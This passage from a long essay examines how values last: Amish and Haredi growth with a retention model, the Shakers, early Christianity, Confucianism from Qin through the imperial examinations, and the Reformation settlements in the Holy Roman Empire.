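The Amish are Protestants, mostly of Swiss and German descent, who drive horse-drawn buggies, restrict the use of phones and usually end their children's schooling at about 14. They numbered several thousand in 1910. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. It attributes the growth to families of five or more children and a retention rate of at least 85%. Retention is the share of a group's children who keep its values as adults. It is fairly easy to measure among the Amish because young adults decide whether to join the church.

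Converts contribute almost nothing to the growth of the Amish population. Cory Anderson, a demographer who studies the Amish, told Penn State that he and his colleagues had found only 154 people who joined over the past 70 or 80 years. The average Amish woman in their records has 6.1 children.

Amish population growth may be slowing. The Young Center says the population doubles about every 20 years, which would take growth of 3.5% a year. Growth averaged 3.2% a year from 2017 to 2026 but was only 2.5% in the last year, and the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2025* (2025) gives about the same rate for the year before. The Amish would number 10 million in about 100 years at 3.2% growth, or about 130 years at 2.5%. These counts rely on almanacs, newsletters and local informants, so the two slow years could reflect changes in reporting.

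*Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compared census surveys with Amish directories and found little or no decline in fertility up to 2021. It found slight signs of birth control among the Amish in general but none among those living on farms without phones, who are probably the strictest. If strict families also keep at least as large a share of their children in the community as other Amish families do, the Amish as a whole will become stricter over time.

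### The Haredim

The Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews. They live largely apart from other Israelis, and many of the men study religious texts full-time. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, estimate that Israel has 1.31 million Haredim, or 12.9% of the population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put the figure at 1.45 million, or 14.3%. Both estimates come from institutes with a stake in the debate. Regev and Miletzky's institute objects to portrayals of Haredim as a threat to the country. The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), which published the higher figure, wants the state to stop subsidising their separation from the rest of society.

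Very large Haredi families are a fairly recent development. According to Regev and Miletzky, Haredi women averaged 4.8 births in 1955, 7.3 in 2003 and 6.2 since 2020. They connect the rise to the ideal of a society in which men devote themselves to study, and suggest that housing costs, women's careers and cuts in child allowances may explain the decline. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community, and about 1.5% of other young Jews join it.

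Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projects that Haredim will make up 32% of the population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky now expect between 18% and 23%, depending on whether women average 5 births or 6.2. The gap is smaller for 2050, for which the Bureau projects 24.4% and the IDI's *Haredim in Israel 2050* estimates about 22%.

It is too early to judge the official forecast for 2065, but it already looks high if Regev and Miletzky's count is right. Its figure for 2025 is 1.45 million Haredim, about 11% more than they found. Cahaner and Malach's total can't show which figure is right, because it matches the 2025 figure in the official forecast, which they reproduce.

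### How departures limit growth

Suppose a minority starts as 1% of the population and has 3 children per person, or 6 per couple, while the majority has 0.8 per person. Children who leave the minority join the majority and adopt its birth rate, nobody moves the other way, and every child survives to adulthood. The table gives the minority's share of the population.

| Generation | 85% of children stay | 50% of children stay |
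|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 45.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 13.7% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 30.1% |
| Long run | 79.5% | 31.8% |

Under the replicator equation with fixed growth rates, the faster-growing group's share would eventually approach 100%. Here it levels off because people keep leaving the group and joining the majority.

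To find the ceiling, let b be the number of children per head in the minority, r the share who stay, and m the number of children per head in the majority. Let R be the number of majority members for each minority member. In each generation the minority grows by a factor of br. The majority grows by a factor of m and also gains b(1 − r) people for each member of the minority. So

new R = (mR + b(1 − r)) ÷ br

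R stops changing when the new value equals the old one, which gives

R = b(1 − r) ÷ (br − m)

With 85% retention, R is 0.45 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.26, so the minority ends up as 1 ÷ 1.26, or about 80%, of the population. With 50% retention, R is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.14, and the minority levels off near 32%. The formula applies only if br is greater than m. Otherwise the minority's share falls towards zero, even if it has more children than the majority.

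| Children per head in the minority | Ceiling with 85% retention | With 70% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 59% | 32% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 36% | 0% |

A group that keeps 85% of its children can therefore halve its birth rate and still end up with two thirds of the population, though it becomes a majority in the twelfth generation instead of the fifth. A group that keeps only half of its children dies out if its birth rate falls by the same proportion.

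Most of a country's people can also be descended from a minority without its values prevailing. If half of the children raised in the minority stayed in it and the two groups did not intermarry, about 92% of the majority in the tenth generation would be descended from people who had left the minority.

The Haredi figures are close to the top of the table. If Haredim keep having 3.1 children per head and retaining 86.5% of them, while other Israeli Jews have 1.15, then in the model Haredim grow from 16% of Israel's Jews today to about 60% in the third generation, roughly 75 years from now. This projection depends on choices that people not yet born will make about family size and religion.

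### The Shakers

The Shakers are a celibate Protestant group, so every new member has to come from outside. They peaked at around 4,500 members in more than twenty villages in the mid-1800s, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline*. If the average member stayed for 30 years, the Shakers would have needed about 150 recruits a year to stay that size.

Some of those recruits were children the Shakers had taken in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory* explains that once Shaker villages stopped serving as orphanages, they could grow only by conversion. No more than 1,000 Shakers remained by about 1905, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*. The 1926 federal census of religious bodies, which American Religious Ecologies has put online, counted 192, 166 of them women.

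The last active Shaker village is at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. Busted Halo's *The Last of the Shakers* reports that 18 recruits joined over about three decades and most left. The Sun Journal reported that a new member in 2025 brought its membership to three.

### Early Christianity

Conversion can also produce very fast growth. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in 40 CE and that their number grew 40% a decade. That gives about 7,500 in the year 100, 218,000 in 200 and 6.3 million in 300, when the Roman Empire had perhaps 60 million people. Stark pointed out that the Mormons had grown at a similar rate for a century. He thought that most converts joined because friends or relatives already had, and that the religion therefore didn't need miracles or mass conversions to spread.

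Births could have supplied only part of this growth. A rate of 40% a decade multiplies a population by 2.3 every 25 years. So many Roman children died that women needed about five births each to keep the population constant, and Christian women would have needed nearly twelve to sustain 40% growth. Israel's Haredim are now growing at the same rate, 3.45% a year, and they can do it almost entirely through births because nearly all their children survive.

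Stark chose his rate to connect two guesses, so its plausible total for the year 300 is not evidence for it. The rate is not very sensitive to those guesses. Starting with 3,000 Christians instead of 1,000 lowers it to 34%, and ending with 3 million instead of 6.3 million lowers it to 36%. But a constant rate is unlikely. The historian Bart Ehrman, in *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), argues that growth was faster at first and then slowed, and he puts the total in 300 at about 3 million. Stark also claimed that Christians had more surviving children because they rejected infanticide and nursed the sick. Much of his evidence is what Christian writers told people to do, which may differ from what people did.

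The most important objection is that Christianity had imperial support after 312, when the emperor Constantine began to favour it. He gave churches money and legal privileges, and his successors had banned pagan sacrifice by the end of the century. On Stark's curve, Christians pass half of the population by 350, and he argues that Constantine was responding to growth that was already under way. But a smooth curve through 312 doesn't show how much of the later growth came from persuasion and how much from imperial favour. Christianity also spread widely in the Persian Empire, but no king converted, and Zoroastrianism remained the state religion until the Arab conquest. The comparison is imperfect because Persian kings sometimes persecuted Christians, but it suggests that Christianity became dominant in Rome in large part because emperors supported it.

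### Kaufmann's forecast

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that strict religious groups will become a larger share of the population during this century. Secular people in rich countries have too few children to replace themselves and have made up the difference by recruiting from moderate religions. Strict groups have more children and lose fewer of them, partly because they live apart from the rest of society. Kaufmann expects secular growth to stall and then reverse as fewer moderates remain to recruit.

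Part of this forecast did badly in an early test. In 2010 Kaufmann, Vegard Skirbekk and Anne Goujon projected that Protestants would fall from 47% of Americans in 2003 to 39% in 2043. The Pew Research Center found that they were already at 40% in 2023–24, while 29% of Americans had no religion. People had left much faster than the projection assumed. However, the share with no religion has hardly changed since about 2020, which is what Kaufmann would expect if that share is near its peak.

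*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) gives his view some theoretical support. It models low fertility as a result of new lifestyles that people pick up from their parents and others. As *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains, the first model starts with 80% of people having a latent preference for small families. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, small families spread at first, but people who prefer large families eventually take over. Low fertility can last only if society keeps inventing lifestyles that attract the children of large families. For example, someone who resisted the appeal of a city career might still adopt a later lifestyle.

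Inherited fertility does not guarantee population growth, even if people with large families become a larger share of the population. Suppose women in the most fertile group average 2.8 children, or 1.4 per head, and 70% of those children stay in the group. The group then shrinks by 2% a generation, because 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98. If everyone else has fewer than one child per head and nobody joins the fertile group, the whole population eventually shrinks too. At present, however, the Amish and the Haredim each grow to more than 2.5 times their size every generation, even after departures, so they will keep growing unless their behaviour changes a great deal.

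Family size passes only weakly from parents to children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports positive correlations between parents' and children's fertility in 28 developed countries, but these correlations are no longer rising. The highest correlation in an early study of the British upper classes was 0.21, so mothers' family size accounted for about 4% of the variation in their daughters'. In France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link weakened by about half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s.

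A weak correlation between individuals doesn't show that a group's norm is weak, though. If nearly everyone in a group has many children, a daughter from a smaller family still grows up among people who expect her to do the same.

The larger risk for Kaufmann's forecast is that a whole group's norm about family size can change quickly. In the 1970s Israel's Arabs had higher fertility than its Haredim, so a forecaster who assumed both rates would last would have expected the Arab population to grow faster. But Arab fertility fell from 6.2 births per woman in 1973 to 2.6 in 2022, according to Regev and Miletzky. In Quebec, Catholic nationalists spoke of a "revenge of the cradle" against English-speaking Canada, but the province's fertility fell from about 4 births per woman in the late 1950s to under 1.5 by the mid-1980s, as most Catholics stopped attending Mass.

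Haredi fertility has also fallen, most of all among families of Middle Eastern and North African origin, from 6.9 births per woman in 2003 to 5.3 in 2023. Growth may itself make isolation harder. Many Haredi families are moving to other cities because they can no longer afford homes in Jerusalem and Bnei Brak, their traditional centres. The few Haredim in Tel Aviv average only 3.4 births per woman, though families who want fewer children may choose to live there. Cahaner and Malach report that 69% of Haredi adults now use the internet, up from 28% in 2008. But contact with outsiders does not always lead people to leave the community. The Amish have had to take up many jobs outside farming as their numbers have grown, yet Anderson thinks an even smaller share of them have left in recent years.

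### Births and votes

In a democracy, a group that grows through births can eventually gain power without persuading anyone else. Israel's two Haredi parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, won 8.2% of the vote in 1992 and 14.1% in 2022. But they had already won 14.0% in 2013, and their share barely changed after that even though the Haredi population grew by about half in the decade to 2025. One reason is that Shas also attracts many non-Haredi voters, who sometimes prefer other parties. Another is that more than half of Haredim are under 20, so much of the added population is still too young to vote.

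A minority can be powerful well before it nears half the electorate. After the 2022 election, the Haredi parties held 18 of the governing coalition's 64 seats in Israel's 120-seat parliament, so the government needed them for its majority. They have used such positions to secure money for religious schools and to protect draft exemptions for men who study full-time. Both policies make it easier to raise a large family within the community and to keep its sons there.

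Other voters can change those policies while they still outnumber the Haredim. In 2003 a government without Haredi parties cut child allowances, and Haredi fertility began to fall soon afterwards, though other causes may have contributed. The argument over the draft will probably get harder to avoid. Haredim already make up 23.5% of those reaching draft age, and the IDI expects that share to reach 40% by 2050. If most Haredi men still do not serve, the army will have to rely on a shrinking share of each generation.

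The Amish have gained much less political power from their growth because most do not vote in national elections. They depend more on the tolerance of judges and legislators. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school after eighth grade. The ruling probably helps the Amish keep their young people, since someone who leaves with eight years of schooling has fewer ways to earn a living.

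## China from the Warring States to the Han dynasty

In 221 BC the state of Qin defeated the last of its rivals and founded the first Chinese empire. Its government largely rejected Confucius's teachings and burned many of the books his followers studied. But Qin fell about fifteen years later, and Confucianism eventually became the Chinese government's official doctrine, which it remained until the early twentieth century. This is MacAskill's leading example of lasting values in *What We Owe the Future*. A Happier World, a video channel that adapted the book, calls it "a great example of value lock-in". The way later rulers recruited officials, rather than the wars that gave Qin control of China, determined which doctrine lasted.

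### Four schools of thought

For more than two centuries before 221 BC, a period known as the Warring States, seven large states fought for control of China. Thinkers travelled from court to court offering rulers advice.

| School | What its thinkers valued | What they wanted rulers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confucians | Respect for parents, proper conduct in each relationship, self-improvement | Set a moral example and employ educated, virtuous men |
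| Mohists | The welfare of everyone, with as much concern for strangers as for relatives | Avoid luxury and wars of aggression |
| Legalists | Order and a powerful state | Reward farming and fighting, and punish crimes harshly |
| Daoists | Simplicity and harmony with the natural course of things | Interfere as little as possible |

The schools disagreed sharply on practical questions, such as what to do about a relative who commits a crime. Confucius said that a son should cover up for a father who steals a sheep. The Legalist Han Fei used a similar story to complain that a good son can be a disloyal subject. When the son of a Mohist leader killed a man, the king of Qin offered to pardon the son because the leader was old and had no other children. According to an ancient account, the leader had his son executed anyway.

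Confucians and Legalists also disagreed about who deserved power. According to Pines's (2016) review of Zhao Dingxin's *The Confucian-Legalist State*, Confucians thought people became "superior men" through their own moral effort, so no ruler could grant or remove that status. Legalists expected most people to fake virtue if it led to a good job. They wanted rulers to promote people only for services to the state, above all in war.

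These labels oversimplify the thinkers' views. Archivists of the later Han dynasty used them to sort books, and many writers borrowed from several schools.

### How Qin won

In the 350s BC a minister named Shang Yang began to reorganise Qin for war. He replaced hereditary noble ranks with ranks that people earned, mostly by fighting well or growing a lot of grain. These ranks brought legal and economic privileges, and sons could not fully inherit them. The *Book of Lord Shang*, a Legalist text named after him, sets a soldier's reward for the head of one armoured enemy at one rank, a plot of farmland and a servant.

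Other measures provided soldiers and food. The government used a census to identify whom it could tax and conscript. Families with two or more adult sons at home paid extra tax, which encouraged the sons to start their own farms. Households were placed in groups, and those in the same group had to report one another's crimes or share the punishment. In 260 BC, during a long battle with the state of Zhao, the king of Qin gave everyone in a nearby region a rank and then called up every male over 15. Qin won, and between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six of its rivals.

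War favoured these methods more reliably than it favoured Qin. Several other states had tried similar reforms. In Chu, nobles killed the reforming minister Wu Qi in 381 BC, as soon as the king who had protected him died. Shang Yang's enemies killed him in 338 BC, but the new king of Qin kept his system. Shang Yang had earlier worked in Wei, where the chief minister is said to have advised the king either to promote him or to kill him, but the king did neither. If the king had promoted Shang Yang, Wei might have unified China with much the same methods.

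The sociologist Dingxin Zhao attributes more of Qin's success to its older culture. He argues that Qin had a weak aristocracy and had learned from partly pastoral neighbours with simpler governments. Pines replies that Qin was culturally conservative before Shang Yang's reforms and that its aristocrats caused as much turmoil as those elsewhere. If Pines is right, the reforms explain more of Qin's success.

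### Burned books and a short-lived dynasty

The king of Qin, now the First Emperor, gave the whole country the same laws, coins, script and weights. In 213 BC his chief minister, Li Si, proposed standardising opinion as well. People had to hand in their copies of the Confucian classics and the writings of the other schools for burning. Anyone who used the past to criticise the present faced death. Books on medicine, divination and farming were exempt, and court scholars could keep the banned works.

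Later tradition adds that the emperor buried 460 Confucian scholars alive. Neininger (1983), in *Burying the Scholars Alive*, accepts the book burning but argues that the burial is a legend. Lu Jia, who had lived under Qin, wrote a long attack on its cruelty for the first Han emperor but never mentioned buried scholars. Jia Yi, who attacked Qin a generation later, mentioned the burned books but not the burial.

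Jia Yi does not mention the 460 scholars whom the Qin emperor is said to have killed. Silence is usually weak evidence, but his is hard to explain if the story is true. He felt he had to excuse the scholars at the Qin court for failing to oppose the emperor, and the killings would have given him a strong excuse. The story first appears about a century after the supposed event, when Confucians were gaining influence at court.

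Qin's book burning probably did less damage than is often assumed. Many historians blame the loss of early Chinese literature more on the rebels who burned the Qin palaces and imperial library in 206 BC. Qin's ideology was also less purely Legalist than its critics claimed. Puett describes how the First Emperor adopted a theory that dynasties follow one another in a natural cycle of five powers, such as water and fire.

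The First Emperor died in 210 BC. Li Si and a palace official forged an order that made the emperor's elder son kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The next year a group of conscripts rebelled after heavy rain delayed them. In the traditional story, they rebelled because the penalty for arriving late was death. But the Qin laws that archaeologists found in 1975 set only fines for officials whose labourers arrived late, and excused delays due to rain, though the rules for soldiers may have been harsher. The revolt spread to the conquered states, and the last Qin ruler surrendered about three years after the emperor's death.

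Lu Jia and Jia Yi blamed Qin's fall on harsh laws and heavy demands for labour. They were trying to frighten Han emperors into ruling gently, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The forged succession and the resentment of people whose states Qin had conquered only a decade earlier probably also mattered a great deal. Shang Yang's system also worked best during a war of conquest, since a government that rewards its soldiers with land and rank has less to offer once it has no neighbours left to conquer.

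### How classical scholars gained office

Liu Bang, a former village official, won the civil war that followed and founded the Han dynasty. He kept most of Qin's administrative system and had little respect for scholars. When the scholar Lu Jia kept quoting the classics, Liu Bang said he had won the empire on horseback, and Lu Jia asked whether he could govern it that way too. For the next sixty years, the court mostly favoured a form of Daoism that recommended low taxes and little interference.

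Emperor Wu, who ruled from 141 to 87 BC, gave official teaching posts only to experts in the Confucian classics. In 124 BC he gave them 50 students, who could get government jobs after a year by passing a test on one of the classics. This group grew into an imperial academy, which had 1,000 students by the 30s BC and, according to Han histories, about 30,000 in the second century AD. One of its founders, Gongsun Hong, had herded pigs before his knowledge of the classics helped him become chancellor. The historian Sima Qian drily remarked that scholars throughout the empire then followed the trend. According to van Ess (2022), in *Ban Gu's View on the "Second Victory" of "Confucianism"*, another scholar, Xiahou Sheng, used to tell his students that the classics were the easiest way to an official post.

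These scholars, called *ru* in Chinese, won a much less complete victory than historians' old phrase "the victory of Confucianism" suggests. Michael Nylan and Nicolas Zufferey have argued that the *ru* of the Han period had no common doctrine and that some did not even follow Confucius. Van Ess prefers to translate the word as "classical experts", because the *ru* shared an education but not necessarily any values.

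Few *ru* reached the top of Emperor Wu's government. Cai (2014), in *Minority as the Protagonists*, found that 141 people held the highest offices under Wu. Of the 77 whose careers Cai could trace, only six were *ru*. Most of Wu's chancellors came from the families of empresses, princes or earlier high officials. Over the next three reigns, the *ru* share of high officials Cai could trace rose from 8% to 32%, or 24 of 74.

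Cai attributes the change to a witch hunt. In 91 BC the ageing emperor became convinced that sorcerers were making him ill. The purges that followed killed tens of thousands of people, including the crown prince, and destroyed many of the families who had monopolised high office. "The resulting power vacuum was filled by men from obscure backgrounds," Cai said in the University of Arkansas's *Historian Argues Confucianism Emerged After Reign of Emperor Wu*.

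Part of the rise may come from how Cai counted. For Emperor Wu's reign she counted the people early historians called *ru*, while for later reigns she counted people with years of classical study. Emperor Wu had also stripped many noble families of their titles in 112 BC, well before the witch hunt. *Ru* could have become more common without any purge if they tended to recommend one another. If every high official chose his successor, and *ru* always chose another *ru* while everyone else did so one time in ten, the *ru* share would rise from 8% to 33% after three rounds and 51% after six.

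The proposed dates for the victory of Confucianism span about a century:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 136–124 BC | Emperor Wu appoints experts in the classics and founds the academy |
| 91–87 BC | The witch hunt removes many established families |
| From 48 BC | Emperor Yuan makes knowledge of the classics a main qualification for the highest offices |
| 33–7 BC | Emperor Cheng rules; the scholar Wang Baoxuan places Confucian supremacy only here |

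Liu (2024), in *On the Supremacy of Confucianism and the Periodization of Confucian Classics Learning*, disputes the last of these dates, so not all recent scholarship favours a late one. But a single decision by Emperor Wu clearly did not settle the matter. Wu's great-grandson, Emperor Xuan, scolded his own son, the future Emperor Yuan, for wanting to rely on classical scholars. Xuan said that the Han had always mixed methods of government, and predicted that his son would ruin the dynasty.

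### Confucian doctrine and Legalist methods

Zhao calls the system that came out of the Han a "Confucian-Legalist state". Confucian ethics justified the emperor's rule and set standards for how officials should behave, while the government kept Legalist tools such as written law codes, censuses and appointed local governors. Engelsberg Ideas' *Gazing back to see China's future* gives a popular version of this idea, describing Chinese political thought as "Confucian on the outside and legalist on the inside". Zhao argues that this combination was resilient enough to survive rebellions, foreign conquests and large economic changes until the revolution of 1911.

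On this account, Qin's values partly survived the dynasty's fall. Its successors kept much of its system of government because they also had to tax and control a large empire.

Pines admires the theory but thinks Zhao underestimates how much the Legalist side weakened. Qin officials registered their subjects meticulously. Han officials also kept detailed registers, but surviving examples contain false figures for people's sex and age, apparently to reduce what their districts owed in tax. Local landowners may have helped falsify them. Officials increasingly came from powerful families and protected those families' interests, as Legalists had predicted they would if rulers trusted men who claimed to be virtuous.

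### The examinations

Under the Han, most candidates for office needed a recommendation from an official. Written examinations became more important in the late sixth century, and in 622 the Tang dynasty opened them to most men. They became a national system that lasted, with some interruptions, until 1905. Emperors benefited because a larger pool of candidates made each official easier to replace. In practice, few poor families could spare a son for years of study.

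*Institutions, Culture, and Human Capital in the Long Run* (Chen, Kung and Ma, 2015) estimates that by the nineteenth century the families of degree holders made up about 2% of the population and received about 24% of the national income. Only about 1.6 people in 10,000 earned the highest degree, the *jinshi*, but nearly 38% of those who did came from families in which nobody had earned it before. Millions of boys therefore had a reason to memorise the Confucian classics, whatever they thought of them.

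Huang (2023), in *The Exam that Broke Society*, argues that the examinations also weakened possible rivals to the state, because talented people who spent their youth preparing for them were not building up churches, businesses or independent schools of thought. A school that did not lead to a career could die out. The Mohists had been the Confucians' main rivals, but they disappeared as an organised movement early in the Han dynasty.

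Foreign conquerors also used the examination system. The Mongols, who completed their conquest of China in 1279, did without the examinations at first but restored them in 1315. The Manchus conquered Beijing in 1644 and held examinations two years later. Korea had adopted a version in 958 without any Chinese conquest. These separate decisions suggest that the examinations survived because rulers kept finding them useful, rather than because Emperor Wu had made his choice hard to reverse.

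Farther west, the Mongols took up the religion of people they had conquered. Hülegü, a grandson of Genghis Khan, sacked Baghdad in 1258 and killed the caliph, the symbolic leader of most of the Muslim world. In 1295 his great-grandson Ghazan converted to Islam while fighting for the throne of Iran, at the urging of a Muslim general whose support he needed. The Mongols in Iran were a small minority who depended on Muslim officials and merchants, and many of Ghazan's soldiers had converted before he did. Islam also became the religion of the Golden Horde, the Mongol state north of the Black and Caspian Seas, under Özbeg Khan after 1313, and the Mongol rulers of Central Asia converted later that century. The Golden Horde is a less clear case because most of its subjects on the steppe were not Muslims. But in all three khanates, the military victory that put the Mongols in power did not determine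 what their descendants would believe.

### What lasted for two thousand years

The texts lasted, although their relative importance changed and rulers could edit them. The Han academy taught the Five Classics, which include poems, speeches and a book of divination. From 1315 the examinations gave priority to the Four Books, with commentaries by the philosopher Zhu Xi, who had died in 1200. One of the four, the *Mencius*, had been a fairly minor work under the Han. In 1394 the first Ming emperor removed 85 passages from it, including some that put the people above the ruler, but the full text was back in use within about twenty years.

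Some social rules lasted too. The Tang legal code of 653 made hitting a parent punishable by death, and so did the Qing code more than a thousand years later. Parents who hit their children usually faced no punishment. This legal treatment is a better example of a persistent value than the texts, because people can read the same book for centuries and want very different things.

Ideas about the universe and the purpose of life changed much more. Buddhism arrived from India during the Han and became very popular after the dynasty fell. Emperor Wu of Liang, who ruled southern China in the sixth century, repeatedly gave himself to a monastery as a servant, and his officials had to buy him back. Zhu Xi's own philosophy was partly a response to Buddhism and borrowed from it, and a Confucian of 100 BC would have found much of his philosophy strange.

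This makes "lock-in" a poor description, even for one country over some centuries. Finnveden and colleagues' definition requires powerful people to be very unlikely to adopt values from outside the surviving set, but Chinese emperors adopted a foreign religion. Family duties and respect for classical learning persisted within a tradition that otherwise changed a great deal.

The effects of the examinations seem to have outlasted them. *Long Live Keju! The Persistent Effects of China's Civil Examination System* (Chen, Kung and Ma, 2020) compares 278 prefectures, which are districts somewhat larger than a county. It measures how many *jinshi* each produced per 10,000 people between about 1368 and 1905, and how many years of schooling its residents had in 2010. Twice as many *jinshi* per person led to 8.5% more schooling, or roughly nine extra months on an average of about 8.8 years.

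Rich places could have produced both more *jinshi* and more schooling. In the 2015 draft, adjusting for wealth, geography and other differences reduced the unadjusted relationship between the two by about 70%. To isolate the effect of the examinations, Chen and colleagues used each prefecture's distance by river from the pine and bamboo that printers needed for ink and paper. Candidates close to these materials could get books more easily. Modern printing had replaced the old technology by about 1900, so the distances should not directly affect schooling now. But cheap books may also have helped people who never sat an examination learn to read. If their descendants valued education as well, the method overstates the examinations' effect.

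According to the draft, families with more *jinshi* among their ancestors also had more schooling, even compared with others in the same prefecture. The effect was smaller in places with more fighting during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against traditional culture and his political opponents. Both results suggest that people passed on a respect for education. But students in 2010 were learning mathematics and science, so this respect was not for any particular Confucian doctrine.

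Researchers disagree about the examinations' other long-term effects. Li and Wang (2022), in *Understanding the long-term effects of Keju*, found that people in prefectures that once had many *jinshi* are now less likely to start businesses. In a 2024 working paper, Shi found that the examinations increased business creation and innovation.

Confucianism declined quickly as an official doctrine once studying it no longer led to a career. The Qing government abolished the civil service examinations in 1905 and fell in 1912, and within a few years many educated young Chinese were blaming Confucius for their country's weakness. In 1966 Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, smashed monuments at his temple and dug up his descendants' graves. According to Sixth Tone's *Is Confucius Really Dead?*, schools that teach the classics have become popular again in the past decade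 or so, and officials now talk about traditional values more often. But the national college entrance examination does not require students to master the Four Books.

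## Religion in the Holy Roman Empire, 1529–1648

The Holy Roman Emperor, whose realm covered Germany and much of the rest of central Europe, had far less control over what his subjects believed than a Chinese emperor, who could usually decide which books future officials had to study. He shared power with several hundred princes, bishops, abbots and self-governing cities. These imperial estates met in an assembly called the Diet. After Martin Luther began attacking Catholic doctrine in 1517, the estates took more than a century to settle which religions the Empire would allow. They voted on the question, fought over it, divided the Empire by territory, and then fought a far worse war before agreeing on a division that lasted.

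### The vote at Speyer

The Edict of Worms outlawed Luther in 1521, but several princes refused to enforce it. In 1526 a Diet at Speyer unanimously agreed that, until the Church held a general council, each estate should handle the edict in a way it could justify to God and the emperor. Lutheran princes took this as an opportunity to reform the churches in their own lands, according to *The 1529 Protest of Speyer*, an essay from the Protestant organisation 1517.

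When the Diet met at Speyer again in 1529, its Catholic majority voted to stop further Lutheran reforms. The resolution, which Kidd's *Documents Illustrative of the Continental Reformation* (1911) reprints, was milder than some accounts suggest, because Lutheran estates did not have to restore Catholicism where this would cause "considerable tumult". But they had to prevent further changes as far as possible and let people attend Mass, while Catholic estates did not have to allow Lutheran services. Philip Schaff adds in his history of the Reformation, available in the online library CCEL, that the Diet refused any toleration to followers of the Swiss reformer Zwingli and ordered the death penalty for Anabaptists, who baptised adults. Schaff thinks the Lutherans were right to fear that a ban on further reform would kill their movement.

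Six princes and fourteen cities protested, which is where the word "Protestant" comes from. They argued that only another unanimous vote could change the unanimous decision of 1526. They also argued that on questions of salvation "every one must stand and give account before God for himself", so a majority could not decide for them.

The argument from unanimity would protect whatever unanimous decision came first. If the Diet of 1526 had unanimously agreed to enforce the Edict of Worms, a single Catholic bishop could have kept it in force forever. The argument from conscience is better, but it implies more than the princes wanted. If nobody can answer to God for anyone else, a prince has no right to choose a religion for his subjects, yet the protesting princes were already doing so, and they also accepted the death penalty for Anabaptists.

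The vote was also a poor measure of what most people in the Empire wanted, because the Diet counted estates, and many of these were bishops and abbots who owed their positions to the Catholic Church. Emperor Charles V nevertheless told the protesters' envoys that he expected obedience, and then held them under arrest for a time, according to CCEL's account of the protest.

### Division by territory

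Charles could not enforce the vote for seventeen years because he needed Lutheran money and soldiers against the Ottoman Empire and France. In 1531 Lutheran princes and cities formed a military alliance, the Schmalkaldic League. Charles attacked it in 1546, after making peace with France and a truce with the Ottomans, and captured its two main leaders the next year. One of his allies was Maurice of Saxony, a Lutheran duke who wanted his cousin's lands and title.

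After winning the war, Charles ordered Protestants to return to most Catholic practices. Many towns and pastors refused, and he had so few officials of his own that he needed local rulers to enforce the order. In 1552 Maurice changed sides, allied himself with France and forced Charles to flee across the Alps.

The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, a rule that lawyers later summed up as *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose realm, his religion"). The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Augsburg, Peace of* (2024) notes that people who disagreed with their prince's choice could emigrate. Free cities that already had both religions had to keep allowing both.

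The peace held for about sixty years, but the text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* left several dangerous gaps:

- **Calvinists.** The peace excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran. The ruler of the Palatinate, one of the most powerful princes, adopted Calvinism a few years later and had no clear legal protection.
- **Bishops.** Many bishops also ruled territories. The two sides could not agree on what should happen if one became a Protestant, so the emperor's brother Ferdinand simply ordered that he must give up his office. When the archbishop of Cologne converted in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.
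- **Cities.** In 1606 Protestants in Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession. The emperor outlawed the city, and the duke of Bavaria occupied it and restored Catholicism.
- **Voting.** The peace did not say whether a majority in the Diet could decide religious disputes. In 1608 Catholics tried to make Protestants return church lands taken since 1552, and several Protestant estates walked out.

### The Thirty Years War

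Bohemia, now mostly in the Czech Republic, had a large Protestant majority and a Catholic Habsburg king. In May 1618 Protestant nobles threw three Habsburg officials out of a window of Prague Castle. All three survived. In *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, the historian Peter Wilson (2018) describes the war that followed as a struggle over the Empire's political and religious balance.

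The rebels deposed their new king, Ferdinand II, and gave his crown to Frederick V, the Calvinist ruler of the Palatinate. Ferdinand, who became emperor in the same week, crushed the revolt in 1620. Denmark, Sweden and France later entered the war against the Habsburgs. The alliances often crossed religious lines. Lutheran Saxony helped Ferdinand defeat the Bohemians, and Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight him.

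Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, estimates that about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died. By his estimate, the Empire lost at least a fifth of its population, a larger share than in either world war. Other recent estimates range from 15% to 35%. Disease killed many more people than combat. The population took about 60 years after the war to recover, according to History Revealed's *Europe's Apocalypse*.

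### Why they did not settle earlier

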